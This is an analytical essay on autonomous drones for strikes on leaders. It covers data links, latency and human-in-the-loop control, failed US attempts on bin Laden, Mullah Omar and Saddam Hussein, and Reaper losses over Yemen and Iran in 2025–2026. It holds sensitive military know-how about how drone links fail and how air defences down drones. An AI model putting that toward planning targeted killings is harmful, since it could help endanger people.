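# Autonomous Aerial Weapons for Strikes on Leaders: Data Links, Endurance and Human Control

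## The weapon, the mission and the argument for autonomy

A leadership strike, sometimes called a counter-leadership strike, is an attack meant to kill or disable the political or military leaders of a state or an armed group. Air forces have attempted such strikes with fighters, bombers, cruise missiles and, since the early 2000s, armed drones. Some military analysts now argue that the best aircraft for these strikes would fly and attack with no radio link to a human operator, at least when the leader is in defended airspace. They expect it to give off fewer signals, react without delay and wait longer than a crewed or remotely piloted aircraft.

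The terms for this mission are loosely defined. Political scientists tend to use "leadership targeting" or "leadership decapitation", and *Does Decapitation Work?* (Johnston 2012) counts captures as well as killings. *Operations Against Enemy Leaders* (Hosmer 2001), a study by the RAND research institute for the US Air Force, covers coups, rebellions and invasions as well as attacks on the leader's person. The argument for autonomy concerns only air attacks on the leader's person.

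### One person, seen briefly

Most air force targets are fixed, large or interchangeable. If one tank in a column escapes, hitting the next one still does some good. But a leadership strike has only one acceptable target, who is often in hiding, may be in view for only minutes and usually has civilians nearby. Leaders who run a state are also protected by its air defences.

Hosmer found that, up to 2001, every direct US attack on a senior enemy leader had failed except one, the shooting-down of Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto's aircraft in the Second World War. The survivors included Fidel Castro, Muammar al-Qaddafi, Saddam Hussein, Slobodan Milosevic and Osama bin Laden. Hosmer gives three reasons. Elaborate security kept attackers away from the leaders and made it hard to get timely intelligence on where they were. Under threat, the leaders moved to safe houses in residential districts or to hardened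 shelters. And the United States limited its own means of attack on legal, political and humanitarian grounds. Hosmer finished the research in March 2001, so the count excludes the drone campaigns of the following two decades, though the obstacles are still relevant. A better aircraft makes it easier to reach a leader, but it does much less to supply missing intelligence and nothing to solve the problem of leaders sheltering among civilians.

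The necessary intelligence is also hard to get. *An Unusually Hard Target* (2011), a Critical Threats Project comment written just after US forces killed bin Laden, points out that planning and travel take time, so the attacker has to know where the person will be when the strike arrives, not just where the person is now.

Air defences add a difficulty that bin Laden's house in Pakistan did not present in the same form. *Bolts from Orion*, a US Air University thesis, describes mobile missile launchers, networked into a dense system, as a huge challenge even for stealth aircraft with precision weapons, and offers autonomy as a way to stay ahead. The argument for autonomous strikes on leaders starts from roughly the same point, although the thesis is about attacking the defences themselves.

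### Four ways to strike, and where the human decision falls

Commanders will normally have chosen the target for a crewed aircraft, but the crew makes the final decision to release the weapon or bring it home. Flying the mission also puts the crew at risk. The United States lost an F-15E fighter over Iran on the night of April 2, 2026. Bringing its two crew members home took 155 aircraft and hundreds of personnel, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

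A remotely piloted aircraft has its crew on the ground, but a person still watches the target on video and decides whether to strike while the aircraft is in the area. The best-known example is the American MQ-9 Reaper, which a pilot and a sensor operator fly, usually from the continental United States. The U.S. Air Force's *MQ-9 Reaper* fact sheet presents it as suited to "high-value, fleeting, and time-sensitive targets", a description that fits a leader.

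With a pre-programmed missile or drone, the human decision comes before launch. Planners load a location, and for some cruise missiles a stored image of the target, and the weapon needs no further input. The War Zone's *Drone Warfare's Terrifying AI-Enabled Next Step Is Imminent* includes in this group the Shahed-136, an Iranian-designed one-way drone that Russia uses against fixed targets in Ukraine. Newer versions of the American Tomahawk missile can exchange data with controllers by satellite during flight, but they do not depend on it. This method works well against a headquarters building, but a leader may leave during the flight, and the missile will still reach the building. The longer the flight, the greater that risk.

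The US defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without ...". People still decide whether to launch, what area to search and what sort of target to allow, but not which particular object the weapon hits. Israel's Harpy has homed in on enemy radars since the early 1990s. It is a loitering munition, a weapon that circles while it looks or waits for a target, then destroys itself in the attack. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) counts the Harpy as arguably autonomous under the US definition.

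Analysts disagree about whether anybody has a weapon that does this against more varied targets. Just Security describes Russia's V2U, which Ukrainian intelligence calls autonomous, as reportedly able to find, select and attack targets without an operator. CSIS says that no one has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on the drone itself, though the V2U comes closest, but later in the same paper says that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. The confusion is probably partly because "autonomy" can refer to selecting a target, such as a truck in a field, or to planning a whole campaign.

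### Flying alone and attacking alone

Autonomous flight means the aircraft navigates, avoids threats and manages itself without an operator, regardless of who decides to attack. Autonomous engagement means the machine itself selects the target and attacks it. Almost all of the debate over leadership strikes depends on this distinction, but people routinely confuse the two.

The Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril, can recognise and track targets and carry out a whole mission by itself. But once it has identified a possible target, an operator must make the final call to attack or abort, according to a 2023 interview with Anduril's chief executive that Just Security cites. The drone therefore flies and does much of its searching autonomously, but people have chosen to set it up and use it without autonomous engagement. A change of policy could turn much the same hardware into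 an autonomous weapon.

Sales literature adds to the confusion. General Atomics' *Predator B MQ 9 Reaper* data sheet lists "remotely piloted or fully autonomous" among the aircraft's features, next to its flight controls. A reader could take that to mean the Reaper attacks on its own, but its two-person crew still guides its weapons. European Security & Defence (2024), a trade magazine, warns that "autonomy" in drone specifications can often be replaced by range, endurance or loiter time. In that usage, a drone with ten hours' autonomy has enough fuel to fly for ten hours.

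Flying without an operator is also ordinary now. Bookstaber's *Unmanned Combat Aerial Vehicles* gives the examples of airliners that take off, cross long distances and land on autopilot, and cruise missiles that hit targets more than a thousand kilometres from their launch point. These examples don't raise the question of a machine choosing whom to kill.

Much of what analysts hope to gain from autonomy comes from operating without a data link, which does not require the aircraft to select its own target. The Shahed, for example, already attacks targets chosen before launch without using a link. Machine selection becomes necessary only when operators cannot reach the aircraft in flight and could not determine the target's position before launch, as with a leader who keeps moving under heavy jamming. For a leader in a known bunker, an ordinary missile would be enough.

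In a leadership strike somebody has always chosen the person, so a manufacturer might say that the machine only carries out a human choice and selects nothing itself. Scharre (2023), in *NOTEWORTHY*, reprints the US policy with notes; Paul Scharre led the group that drafted the original version in 2012. The policy's category of semi-autonomous weapons covers those meant to engage only "individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Under this wording, it is arguable whether naming a person in advance counts as selecting the target if a machine later identifies the figure in front of its sensor as that person. Treating that match as part of the selection seems more sensible, since an error there kills somebody else.

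### The link and the loop

A data link is the connection that carries commands to an aircraft and brings back video and status reports. Video needs by far the most capacity. A steering command is a few numbers, while video good enough to judge who is standing in a courtyard needs a strong and steady connection.

The signal usually travels by one of two paths. Direct radio needs a clear line between the operator's antenna and the aircraft, so hills, buildings and the curve of the Earth block it. The War Zone puts the operators of small attack drones within about a dozen miles in many cases, and often much closer. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Future Force* gives about 110 miles as the practical range of radio links for drones without satellite equipment. Other drones, balloons or masts can relay the signal farther, but each relay adds another possible point of failure.

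Satellite relay works across oceans, but the equipment adds cost and requires a larger aircraft. A team near the runway handles the Reaper's take-off and landing over direct radio, and a distant crew flies the rest of the mission by satellite.

Jamming can degrade a data link without cutting it. In C4ISRNET's *To understand autonomous weapons think about electronic warfare* (2018), Scharre compares what might survive heavy jamming to a 1990s telephone modem, with enough capacity for a low-resolution snapshot perhaps every other second. A person could still supervise an aircraft over such a link, but not pilot it.

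Military writers describe the human's role by its relation to a "loop", the cycle of finding a target, deciding and attacking. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack. With a human on the loop, the machine may attack unless a supervising person stops it. With a human out of the loop, the weapon needs no approval after activation and no supervisor stands ready to stop it. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for US legislators, matches these phrases to the Pentagon's categories. It also explains that US policy does not prohibit autonomous weapons, contrary to a common misconception.

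A person on the loop needs a working link to veto an attack. If the link fails and the weapon continues attacking, the human is out of the loop, regardless of how the manufacturer markets it. A person in the loop may need no link. The Congressional Research Service classifies "fire and forget" missiles as semi-autonomous, human-in-the-loop weapons because a person chooses the target before launch. "A human in the loop" can therefore describe a crew that watches a house for six hours and approves the shot, or a planner who entered an address the night before. When the target moves and lives among civilians, the crew has much more control over the strike than the planner.

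### Three claims and their doubts

The War Zone gives one of the fullest statements of the case for cutting the data link, in a warning mostly about cheap drones that hunt vehicles and air-defence launchers far behind the front. Extending the argument to leaders is a significant step, because a weapon sent after vehicles succeeds if it hits any vehicle of the right type, while one sent after a leader must hit a particular person. Still, the reasoning has the same parts in both settings, and each part implies a prediction that evidence from real systems and strikes can support or contradict.

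One argument for autonomy is that a drone without a data link gives an enemy less to detect or jam. A drone in near-constant contact with its operator emits radio or other signals that can reveal its presence. The operator's own transmissions can reveal where the operator is, and Russian units have used them to hunt Ukrainian drone crews. The enemy can also jam the link by transmitting enough noise that the receiver can't make out the signal. Inside Unmanned Systems adds that maintaining a command link may conflict with the "silent running" needed to enter hostile airspace unnoticed.

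Radar can still detect a drone that transmits nothing, because it works by bouncing its own signal off the aircraft. The War Zone accepts that defenders will still shoot such drones down, and that jamming satellite navigation can degrade some of them. If defences destroy silent drones about as often as those with data links, this part of the argument for autonomy is weak for strikes on a capital city, even if it is strong for attacks on trenches.

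The argument that autonomy makes a strike faster rests on latency, the delay between an event at the aircraft and the moment an operator's response takes effect there. Part of the delay is the time signals take to travel. A geostationary satellite, which stays above the same point on the equator, is about 36,000 kilometres up, so a picture relayed through it takes roughly a quarter of a second to reach the crew, and the command takes as long to get back. Equipment and human reactions add more. An aircraft that needs no reply from the ground avoids these delays, which could matter if a leader is in the open only while walking to a car.

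Half-second delays probably do little to protect leaders. The Critical Threats Project says the difficulty lies in finding the person and predicting their next move, work that took ten years in bin Laden's case. Cutting the link could even slow a strike, because news that the target has moved would normally reach the aircraft through it. US policy exempts some supervised autonomous weapons from senior review when they defend against time-critical attacks, but Scharre notes that the exemption covers only targets such as aircraft and missiles, not people.

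The claim about waiting combines two changes that are better considered separately: removing the crew from the aircraft and removing the data link. Endurance is how long an aircraft can stay in the air, and time on station is what remains of it after the flight out and back. Removing the crew helps because a pilot on board gets tired and would be at risk circling over an enemy capital. Removing the link helps a small drone with no satellite equipment, which could then search well beyond radio range. The War Zone describes hypothetical long-range drones spending considerable time over areas hundreds of miles from their launch point.

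For larger aircraft, the data link hardly seems to limit how long they can wait. General Atomics gives the Reaper a maximum endurance of 27 hours on surveillance missions, or 35 with an extended-range kit. The Reaper uses a link the whole time, and its crews can change shifts on the ground. A remotely piloted aircraft can therefore already watch a house for most of a day, unless air defences shoot it down or drive it off.

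## Early leadership strikes by missile, Predator and bomber, 1998 to 2003

At first, surveillance and attack required separate machines. In the late 1990s the United States often had reports of where Osama bin Laden was, but the only weapons it was prepared to use against him were cruise missiles on ships in the Arabian Sea. The delay that mattered then was hours long, whereas the signal latency cited in the case for autonomy is about half a second.

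That delay has four parts. Finding lasts from the leader's arrival at a place until the officials in charge have a report they believe. Deciding is the time those officials take to authorise an attack. Flying is the time the weapon needs to reach the place, including any time spent moving a ship or aircraft into range. Hitting means striking the right building or vehicle and killing the leader without killing everyone nearby. It takes little time, but it can prolong the decision because officials hesitate to approve a strike they expect to kill bystanders.

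### Missiles from the Arabian Sea

On August 7, 1998, al-Qaeda bombed the US embassies in Kenya and Tanzania. The next day, CIA director George Tenet brought the president's senior advisers intelligence that terrorist leaders, including bin Laden, would soon meet at a camp near Khowst, Afghanistan. The advisers quickly agreed to strike the meeting, according to *Responses to Al Qaeda's Initial Assaults*, a chapter of the 9/11 Commission's report. Conditions were unusually good for a leadership strike because planners had nearly two weeks' notice and the camp was away from towns, in an area the CIA described as effectively a military cantonment.

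President Bill Clinton and his advisers decided on the strike in the early hours of August 20, and Navy ships fired later that day. Most of the missiles hit their intended targets but killed no terrorist leader, and one went astray and killed several people in a Pakistani village. Clinton's national security adviser, Samuel Berger, recalled that a review by Tenet had concluded that the missiles killed 20 to 30 people in the camps and probably missed bin Laden by a few hours. The 9/11 Commission found no documentation of that review.

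According to the 9/11 Commission, by December 1998 ships already waiting in the Arabian Sea could fire missiles "within a few hours" of receiving target data. The missiles then had to fly to the target. The Commission gives no single figure for the time from order to impact, but its *Staff Statement No. 6* lists the steps: ships moved into position, officials authorised the strike, crews prepared the missiles, and the missiles flew. Officials worried that bin Laden would move during those hours, even if the last sighting had been current.

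Long flights also leave time to warn the target. The missiles had to cross Pakistan, and some officials in Washington suspected that a Pakistani official had tipped off the Taliban or bin Laden. According to the staff statement, the US government had information that Hamid Gul, a former head of Pakistani military intelligence, promised Taliban leaders in July 1999 three or four hours' warning of any new launch, as he had given "last time". This suggests that word of the 1998 strike got out between the order and the impact, though it doesn't prove that a warning saved bin Laden.

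The failed strike also made bin Laden harder to find. He began changing his sleeping place frequently and unpredictably, and he added bodyguards. Al-Qaeda's leaders stopped using one means of communication almost immediately after a newspaper leak.

### Three chances passed up

On December 20, 1998, intelligence indicated that bin Laden would spend the night in a house at the governor's residence in Kandahar. Gary Schroen, the CIA's lead officer in the field, urged, "Hit him tonight." Clinton's advisers held a teleconference and decided not to recommend a missile strike. General Anthony Zinni, who commanded US forces in the region, had predicted that a strike would kill or wound well over 200 bystanders, while an intelligence officer on the Joint Staff estimated half as many. Richard Clarke, the White House counterterrorism coordinator, wrote a few weeks later that the advisers had thought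 the intelligence only half reliable. The head of the CIA's bin Laden unit remembered CIA director George Tenet giving another reason, which was that no one had seen bin Laden for a few hours. Later intelligence appeared to show that bin Laden left before the missiles would have arrived, so a strike would probably have killed many people and missed him.

In February 1999 bin Laden was staying beside a desert hunting camp where few bystanders were at risk. The military began preparing a strike on February 8 and expected to be ready to fire on the morning of the 11th, but by the 12th he had apparently left. Speed was only part of the problem, because the CIA had a detailed description of the main camp but could not locate bin Laden's quarters as precisely. The camp's visitors were also from the United Arab Emirates, possibly including a prince. Clarke considered the intelligence dubious, while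 Schroen considered it very reliable and still believed years later that the United States had lost a chance to kill bin Laden.

The third case gives the strongest reason to doubt that a faster weapon would have solved the problem. In May 1999 CIA sources reported on bin Laden's movements in and around Kandahar for five days and nights. The missiles were ready, and the head of the bin Laden unit counted three chances in 36 hours. A senior military officer called it "a fat pitch, a home run", but no order came. The officer understood that Tenet had put the odds of the intelligence being right at 50-50. Tenet later remembered a single uncorroborated source, although the 9/11 Commission describes detailed reporting from several. The United States had also just bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake because of faulty intelligence, which may have made officials more cautious.

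The missile's flight time raised the standard of proof for a strike, even though five days was plenty of time for it to arrive. Senior officials said they lacked "actionable intelligence", meaning precise information on where bin Laden would be and how long he would stay. A weapon that could arrive within a minute would have mostly removed the need to know how long he would stay.

After the December decision, Pentagon planners worked on using the AC-130, a crewed gunship that could fire more precisely than a salvo of cruise missiles. It could fly a little over 2,000 miles without refuelling, and the rescue aircraft that had to stand by for its crew had even less range, so both needed a base in the region. That would have required an agreement with Pakistan or another neighbouring country. Nobody in Washington formally proposed one, and the gunships never deployed.

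### The Predator before and after its missile

Around the start of 2000, the Joint Staff assigned a small team to find a reliable way for the United States to observe bin Laden. The aim was to "reduce the lag time between sighting and striking", according to the 9/11 Commission's *From Threat to Threat*. One idea, later dropped as impractical, was to put a powerful telescope on a mountain near one of his training camps. Another was to use the Predator, a small, remotely piloted aircraft that sent back video. After a long argument over who would pay, the White House made the CIA and the Pentagon share the cost of a trial.

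The Predator first flew over Afghanistan on September 7, 2000. It filmed a tall man in a white robe, surrounded by guards, at Tarnak Farms, bin Laden's compound outside Kandahar. It filmed him there again on September 28. Analysts concluded that he was probably bin Laden, based largely on his height, his guards and the location. Ben Bonk, a senior CIA counterterrorism official, later told the 9/11 Commission that he could not guarantee the identification from the video.

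No strike followed either sighting because, according to the Mitchell Institute, an American air power think tank, the authorities could not organise one in time. The drone had made it quicker to find bin Laden, but the weapons were still on ships. Before the flights began, Berger had written that he would want "more than verified location" and would need to know bin Laden's pattern of movements, to have some assurance that bin Laden would stay put.

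The Air Force planned to arm the Predator before these frustrating sightings, although they are usually given as the reason. According to Air & Space Magazine's *Hellfire Meets Predator*, General John Jumper, who headed the Air Force's Air Combat Command, announced the plan on May 1, 2000, four months before the first Afghan flight and for reasons unconnected with bin Laden. Jumper had commanded US air forces in Europe and seen Predators at work in the Balkans. Adding a missile was a small step because the Air Force had already ordered a laser designator for the aircraft in April 1999, which would let it mark a target for another aircraft's weapon to home in on.

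The Afghan flights made the project urgent for White House officials, who had watched the video of the man in white. In July 2001 Stephen Hadley, the deputy national security adviser, directed the CIA and the Pentagon to have weapons-capable Predators deployed by September 1. The deadline slipped, partly because the Hellfire was an anti-tank missile whose warhead needed changes before it would be effective against people. An armed Predator would remove nearly all of the missile's flying time, but in the version the Air Force planned until mid-2001, the Hellfire could not hit a moving vehicle.

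A few officials were also reluctant to send the unarmed aircraft back in the meantime. Taliban fighter jets had tried and failed to intercept a Predator in 2000. Cofer Black, who ran the CIA's Counterterrorist Center, worried that a shootdown would let the Taliban parade the wreckage on television and might end the programme before the armed version was ready. He had this concern even though Afghanistan's air defences were weak by the standards of most states.

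Nobody had settled who would fire the armed Predator. Cruise missile strikes followed the normal chain of command, with the president approving the strike and the Navy launching it. With the Predator, the CIA might be flying an Air Force aircraft with an Air Force missile to kill a named man. Tenet asked what the chain of command would be and "Who takes the shot?" When two of his senior colleagues said they would happily pull the trigger, he was appalled and told them that neither they nor he had the authority. In August 2001 a committee of deputies agreed that a CIA drone strike on bin Laden would be legal, but left cabinet-level officials to choose who would authorise it. On September 4, a week before al-Qaeda attacked New York and Washington, those officials discussed the choice between the CIA and the Defense Department, but agreed only that the United States needed the armed Predator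 and that it was not ready.

### Kandahar, October 2001

The United States began bombing Afghanistan on October 7. Lieutenant General Charles Wald, who ran the air campaign, said the initial Taliban threat to US aircraft was gone "within the first 15 minutes or so", according to *Enduring Freedom* in Air & Space Forces Magazine. A slow drone could then circle over Kandahar largely undisturbed. That night a CIA Predator followed a small convoy that its operators believed was carrying Mullah Omar, the Taliban's leader.

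Three parties had some claim to decide what happened next. The CIA controlled the drone and its missiles. Wald and his deputy, David Deptula, were watching the same video at a command centre in Saudi Arabia and could send fighter-bombers. Deptula was amazed to learn that General Tommy Franks, the overall commander of the war, intended to decide personally whether anyone bombed the building they believed Omar was in.

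The journalist Richard Whittle, who wrote a history of the Predator, reconstructed the timings. The convoy entered Kandahar at 1:10 a.m. local time on October 8 and stopped a few minutes later outside a compound, where some of the passengers went inside. At 2:12 Deptula told subordinates to get a direct line to the CIA. A new set of fighter-bombers would arrive at about 3:10, almost two hours after the convoy stopped, although an armed aircraft had been overhead throughout.

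In an interview with Public Radio Tulsa (2016), Deptula described watching Omar and his aides leave a compound and go into a group of very small adobe huts. Commanders chose the Predator's much smaller missile over a 1,000-pound bomb because the bomb might kill innocent people. The CIA then fired the missile before Deptula or Wald expected it.

The first American drone strike hit an empty truck. In *The Story of America's Very First Drone Strike*, Deptula asks why anyone would shoot at a truck when the Taliban leadership was in an adjacent building and aircraft with bigger weapons were two minutes away. The strike set off a fight between the Air Force, Franks's headquarters and the CIA. Wald was so angry that he threatened to call off the rest of the first night's bombing. Deptula concedes that in the rush to war people paid little attention to who was in charge of the drone, and says it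 remains unclear who gave the order to fire.

Accounts of the night differ. The earliest was a New Yorker report, relayed by The Independent a week later, that the Predator had found Omar fleeing the city but that no one involved had the authority to "push the button". In later accounts someone did fire, but at the wrong moment and at the wrong target, though these accounts also agree that authority was the problem.

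Deptula's view that this was a lost strategic opportunity deserves some caution. It depends on Omar having been in the building, which nobody confirmed, and on accepting the deaths of whoever else was inside. Franks may have had decent reasons for wanting to make that choice himself. Still, the case makes it unusually easy to separate flying time from decision time. The armed drone had cut flying time to almost nothing, so the delay came from deciding. The drone could keep watch while people argued, but it could not show who was indoors. Its small missile suited a truck or a group in the open but was a poor choice for killing someone inside a building.

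Without a data link, commanders would have had to settle this argument before take-off. They would have had to agree on how sure they needed to be, which buildings to spare and how many bystanders to risk before they had seen the compound, although they could not agree even while watching it.

Clearer authority did help in Yemen. On November 3, 2002, a CIA Predator over Marib province was tracking a moving vehicle with six terrorism suspects inside. Lieutenant General Michael DeLong, Franks's deputy, watched the video from a room in Florida and gave the final go-ahead, according to Airwars' *'OK, fine. Shoot him.'* (2012). The CIA, which had found the target, and DeLong, who could approve the attack, were watching the same video, and this time the strike killed its target. However, a car on a road in Marib was much easier to hit than a leader hiding in a city like Baghdad.

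### Fifty strikes in Iraq

The invasion of Iraq in March 2003 gave the United States many more chances to attack leaders from the air, with its aircraft now operating over the country around the clock. On April 7 a B-1B bomber that was already airborne attacked a site in Baghdad's Mansour district, where intelligence indicated Saddam Hussein was. The crew said they dropped the bombs about 12 minutes after receiving the order. Saddam survived, and US troops captured him that December.

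In *Off Target*, its report on the air war in Iraq, Human Rights Watch (2003) counted 50 strikes on top Iraqi leaders, none of which killed its intended target. The organisation put the civilian deaths in the dozens, while Voice of America, covering the report, gave the figure as nearly 100.

The main cause was the way US intelligence found its targets. Many Iraqis used Thuraya satellite phones, which contain a chip that calculates the phone's position, and US intelligence tracked the phones by intercepting their signals. According to passages of *Off Target* reprinted by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the military then attacked the phone's coordinates. Those coordinates were accurate only to within about 100 metres. A circle with that radius covers roughly three hectares, which in a Baghdad neighbourhood can include a great many homes. A satellite-guided bomb would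 land very close to the point the crew had entered, but the leader could be in any of the surrounding houses.

Other intelligence should have confirmed which building the phone was in and that the leader was with it, but Human Rights Watch found this corroboration inadequate. Pentagon officials told Human Rights Watch that the target of one attack that hit civilian homes had been Watban Ibrahim Hasan, Saddam's half-brother.

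A Pentagon official, who had not yet read the report, responded that attacks on leaders can shorten a war. He also said that civilian casualties had been lower than expected, even though the Iraqi government had deliberately put civilians in harm's way. The chance of shortening a war may make a strike worth attempting, but it doesn't explain why 50 attempts had killed no leaders. His claim about casualties concerns the war as a whole rather than these strikes.

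The Iraqi record is probably the strongest evidence from this period that faster delivery cannot make up for an inaccurate location. At least in the Mansour strike, aircraft were already overhead, so the flight to the target was short. The bombs were accurate, and the errors were in locating the leaders. A drone with a good camera might have helped by watching the houses inside the circle before the attack, if it had survived over the city and the leader had gone outdoors. Its operators would still have had to recognise him. An aircraft sent to the same coordinates with no link and no better intelligence would have started with the same three-hectare area. To reduce casualties from these strikes, Human Rights Watch's Bonnie Docherty recommended getting better intelligence or not carrying them out (RFE/RL 2003).

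## Reaper losses over Yemen and Iran, 2025 and 2026

The MQ-9 Reaper, which entered US Air Force service in 2007, can watch a house for a day before a strike, a capability the United States needed over Baghdad in 2003 in addition to its many bombers. For most of its service, the Reaper flew over countries whose insurgents had few weapons that could reach it. Over Yemen in 2025 and Iran in 2026 it faced working air defences, and the United States lost dozens. These losses are a useful test of the argument for autonomy because the Reaper relies on its data link for almost everything.

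### A slow aircraft with a distant crew

The Reaper is a propeller aircraft, 36 feet long with a 66-foot wingspan. Air & Space Forces Magazine lists its cruising speed as 230 miles per hour, less than half an airliner's, and its ceiling as 50,000 feet. The same magazine's *MQ-9s Over Iran* says it carries daylight and infrared cameras, a laser that marks targets, and up to 3,850 pounds of missiles and bombs. Its long, straight wings and small engine let it stay up for more than a day but also keep it slow.

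A Reaper's launch team and remote crew may be on different continents. In September 2023 a team in Africa launched a Reaper that a crew in Ohio then flew by satellite over the Middle East, where it crashed into the sea. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Report* attributes the crash to an inexperienced pilot's errors, which an overbearing supervisor made worse.

### Counting the losses

The United States lost seven Reapers over Yemen in just over three weeks, on March 31 and April 3, 9, 13, 18, 19 and 22, 2025. The aircraft were attacking or watching the Houthis, an Iran-backed movement that had been firing on ships in the Red Sea. *Trump administration strikes on Houthi rebels have cost $200 million* (Baldor, 2025) reported that three of the losses came within a week, which suggested that Houthi targeting had improved. One defence official said that hostile fire was the likely cause but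 that investigations were still under way.

The war with Iran began on February 28, 2026, with joint US and Israeli strikes. By April 1, the United States had lost 16 Reapers, according to a CBS News report cited in Xinhua's *U.S. military loses 16 MQ-9 Reaper drones in war with Iran* (2026). CBS raised its count to 24 later in April, according to TRT World's *US drone losses mount against Iran in the Middle East war*. On July 8, a US official said Iran had downed roughly 30, according to ABC News' *Iran has shot down 30 US Reaper drones, US official says* (2026). On August 13, three officials told the Washington Post that the military had lost at least 45, about a quarter of its fleet. The Philadelphia Inquirer republished the story as *U.S. military has lost roughly 25% of its Reaper drones*.

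The latest official tally is the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated on October 5. It lists 81 US aircraft as lost or damaged, including 45 Reapers. The Reaper figure comes from an August 13 press report, so it does not cover later losses. Nieberg (2026), in *81 US military fighters, helicopters, and drones have been lost or damaged*, notes that the researchers had to use public sources because the Pentagon did not answer their inquiries.

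The count rose from 30 to 45 in five weeks, probably because fighting had picked up again in July as the ceasefire collapsed and because the two figures measured different things. The July official counted Reapers that Iran had downed, while the August officials counted every Reaper lost in the war, including those that crashed on their own.

The Washington Times (2026) also used the number 45, but for a different count. It reported in June that at least 45 Reapers had been lost in the Middle East since 2017, of which 17 fell in clashes with the Houthis, leaving 28 for the Iran war. Defence24's *US MQ-9 Reaper losses* puts the Iran war's toll at about 42 Reapers by early May and concludes that losses then almost stopped. The 42 looks like a misreading of an earlier congressional count, which covered aircraft of every type, according to Air Force Times' *Congressional report tallies 42 US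 aircraft lost or damaged* (2026). If the true figure for the spring was nearer 28, the United States kept losing Reapers at a serious rate through the summer.

The share of the fleet lost is also uncertain. The "roughly 25%" is based on a prewar fleet of 185 Reapers, about 165 in the Air Force and 20 in the Marine Corps. The Marines lost none, so if all 45 lost Reapers belonged to the Air Force, it lost 27 percent of its fleet. The 185 excludes Reapers flown by intelligence agencies, and nobody has said whether any of those are among the 45.

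In May a general told the Senate that the Air Force was down to about 135 Reapers, which is consistent with a starting fleet of 165 and press reports of nearly 30 losses by then. Comparisons with earlier years are misleading because the Air Force was already retiring Reapers. Stassis (2026), in *Heavy losses of MQ-9 Reaper to factor in future plans to divest*, reports that the inventory has more than halved since fiscal year 2022, but much of that decline came before the war.

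### Missiles, crashes and failed links

Most of the lost Reapers were probably shot down. If Iran had downed about 30 by early July, at most about 15 of the 45 lost by August had other causes, and probably fewer, since Iran kept shooting in between. ABC News' *More than a dozen $16M Reaper drones have been destroyed* (2026) reported in March that incoming fire had destroyed other Reapers at their bases.

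Some of the surface-to-air missile systems that threatened Reapers use infrared sensors or cameras to find aircraft. These sensors are passive, so they give less warning than radar-guided systems, which send out a signal that can alert the target. Current and former officials told Air & Space Forces Magazine that such systems were particularly effective against Reapers over Yemen. Like radar, an infrared sensor can find an aircraft that transmits nothing and receives no commands, because the engine still gives off heat.

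None of the officials quoted on these losses said that Iran had tracked a Reaper by its transmissions, as Russian units do to find Ukrainian drone crews. Iran may have done so, and officials would have good reason not to disclose it. But even without a data link, a Reaper would be slow and unstealthy, and Iran could still look for it by other means. The Yemen and Iran losses therefore give little support to the claim that an aircraft without a link would survive better. They don't disprove it, because nobody has flown a Reaper without a link in the same airspace for comparison.

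It is also hard to say how much worse the Reaper did than crewed aircraft. Houston Cantwell, a retired general who flew both F-16s and Reapers, says in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Chief* that the comparison depends on how often each type circled within range of Iranian missiles, which is unknown. Iran also shot down an F-15E and an A-10 attack aircraft and damaged an F-35 stealth fighter. Cantwell thinks any aircraft that loiters over a target area is vulnerable, with or without a pilot on board.

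The best evidence that data link failures contributed to the losses comes from a fourth official, who told the Washington Post that an unspecified number of the Reapers crashed after their operators lost the link to them. The official did not say whether jamming, a faulty part or something else broke the connection.

Links also fail without enemy interference. At an air base in Kuwait in September 2020, a Reaper swerved off the runway after landing because another American crew was trying to launch a second Reaper on the same radio frequency, according to Air Combat Command's *MQ-9A Accident Investigation Report Released*. In September 2017 a Predator, the Reaper's smaller predecessor, crashed after 16 hours in flight. It had lost its satellite link about a minute after a new crew took over, and investigators never found out why, according to Air Force Times' *Predator drone crashed after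 signal loss, report says* (2019).

A lost link shouldn't normally bring an aircraft down, because crews load an emergency route before the flight for it to follow if the connection drops. In August 2017 another Predator lost its satellite link over southeastern Turkey, did not attempt its emergency route and crashed, according to Air Force Times' *That second Predator crash in four days back in 2017* (2019). The feature that failed was a simple form of autonomous flight. Better software might have saved that aircraft and some of those lost in the Iran war, without letting any of them choose a target.

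Autonomy would not help in many other accidents. A Reaper crashed in the Middle East or a neighbouring region in August 2025 after a chafed wire disrupted its fuel control, according to Air Combat Command's *MQ-9A Abbreviated Accident Investigation Report Released* (2026). *US destroyed a lost Reaper drone after hard landing in Middle East* (White, 2026) describes what appears to be the same accident. The data link still worked, and the remote crew flew the aircraft without power for nearly ten minutes before a forced landing.

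### What half a second costs

The half-second delay in a satellite link comes from distance alone. The picture and the crew's command each travel up to the satellite and back down, which makes four legs of at least 35,800 kilometres, or about 143,000 kilometres. Radio waves travel at 300,000 kilometres per second, so the minimum delay is 0.48 seconds. The satellite is rarely straight overhead, so the legs are usually longer and the delay can reach about 0.55 seconds, not counting processing or human reaction time.

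During a half-second control delay, a Reaper at cruising speed moves about 50 metres, a car in city traffic about 7 metres, and a person walking less than one. The delay matters most when the aircraft has to respond quickly, as in a landing, where a pilot correcting for a gust would always be half a second late. This is a good reason to have a launch team beside the runway with a direct radio link. The U.S. Air Force now describes a crew in the United States commanding "the entire mission" over long-distance links, which suggests that the aircraft can land itself.

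An incoming missile also leaves little time to respond. Suppose, for illustration, that a missile averages 700 metres per second and the aircraft detects it 10 kilometres away. The crew has about 14 seconds. If a person takes a second and a half to notice and respond, and the link adds half a second, there is still enough time. If the aircraft detects the missile only 2 kilometres away, the same two-second response takes up most of the remaining time, which is less than three seconds. An automatic response would avoid both delays, so the gain could be large against a passive system that gives late warning, although neither a pilot nor a computer could respond with no warning at all.

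A faster response also helps only if the aircraft can evade or counter the missile. Two F-16 pilots won medals for evading Houthi missiles over Yemen in 2025, but a Reaper is far less agile than an F-16. General Atomics sells pods for the Reaper with flares, radar-reflecting strips and jammers, but Cantwell says in Task & Purpose's *The Iran war took a toll on the Air Force's Reaper fleet* that until now no one had thought them worth the investment. Responding half a second sooner would probably make little difference to a Reaper without such equipment.

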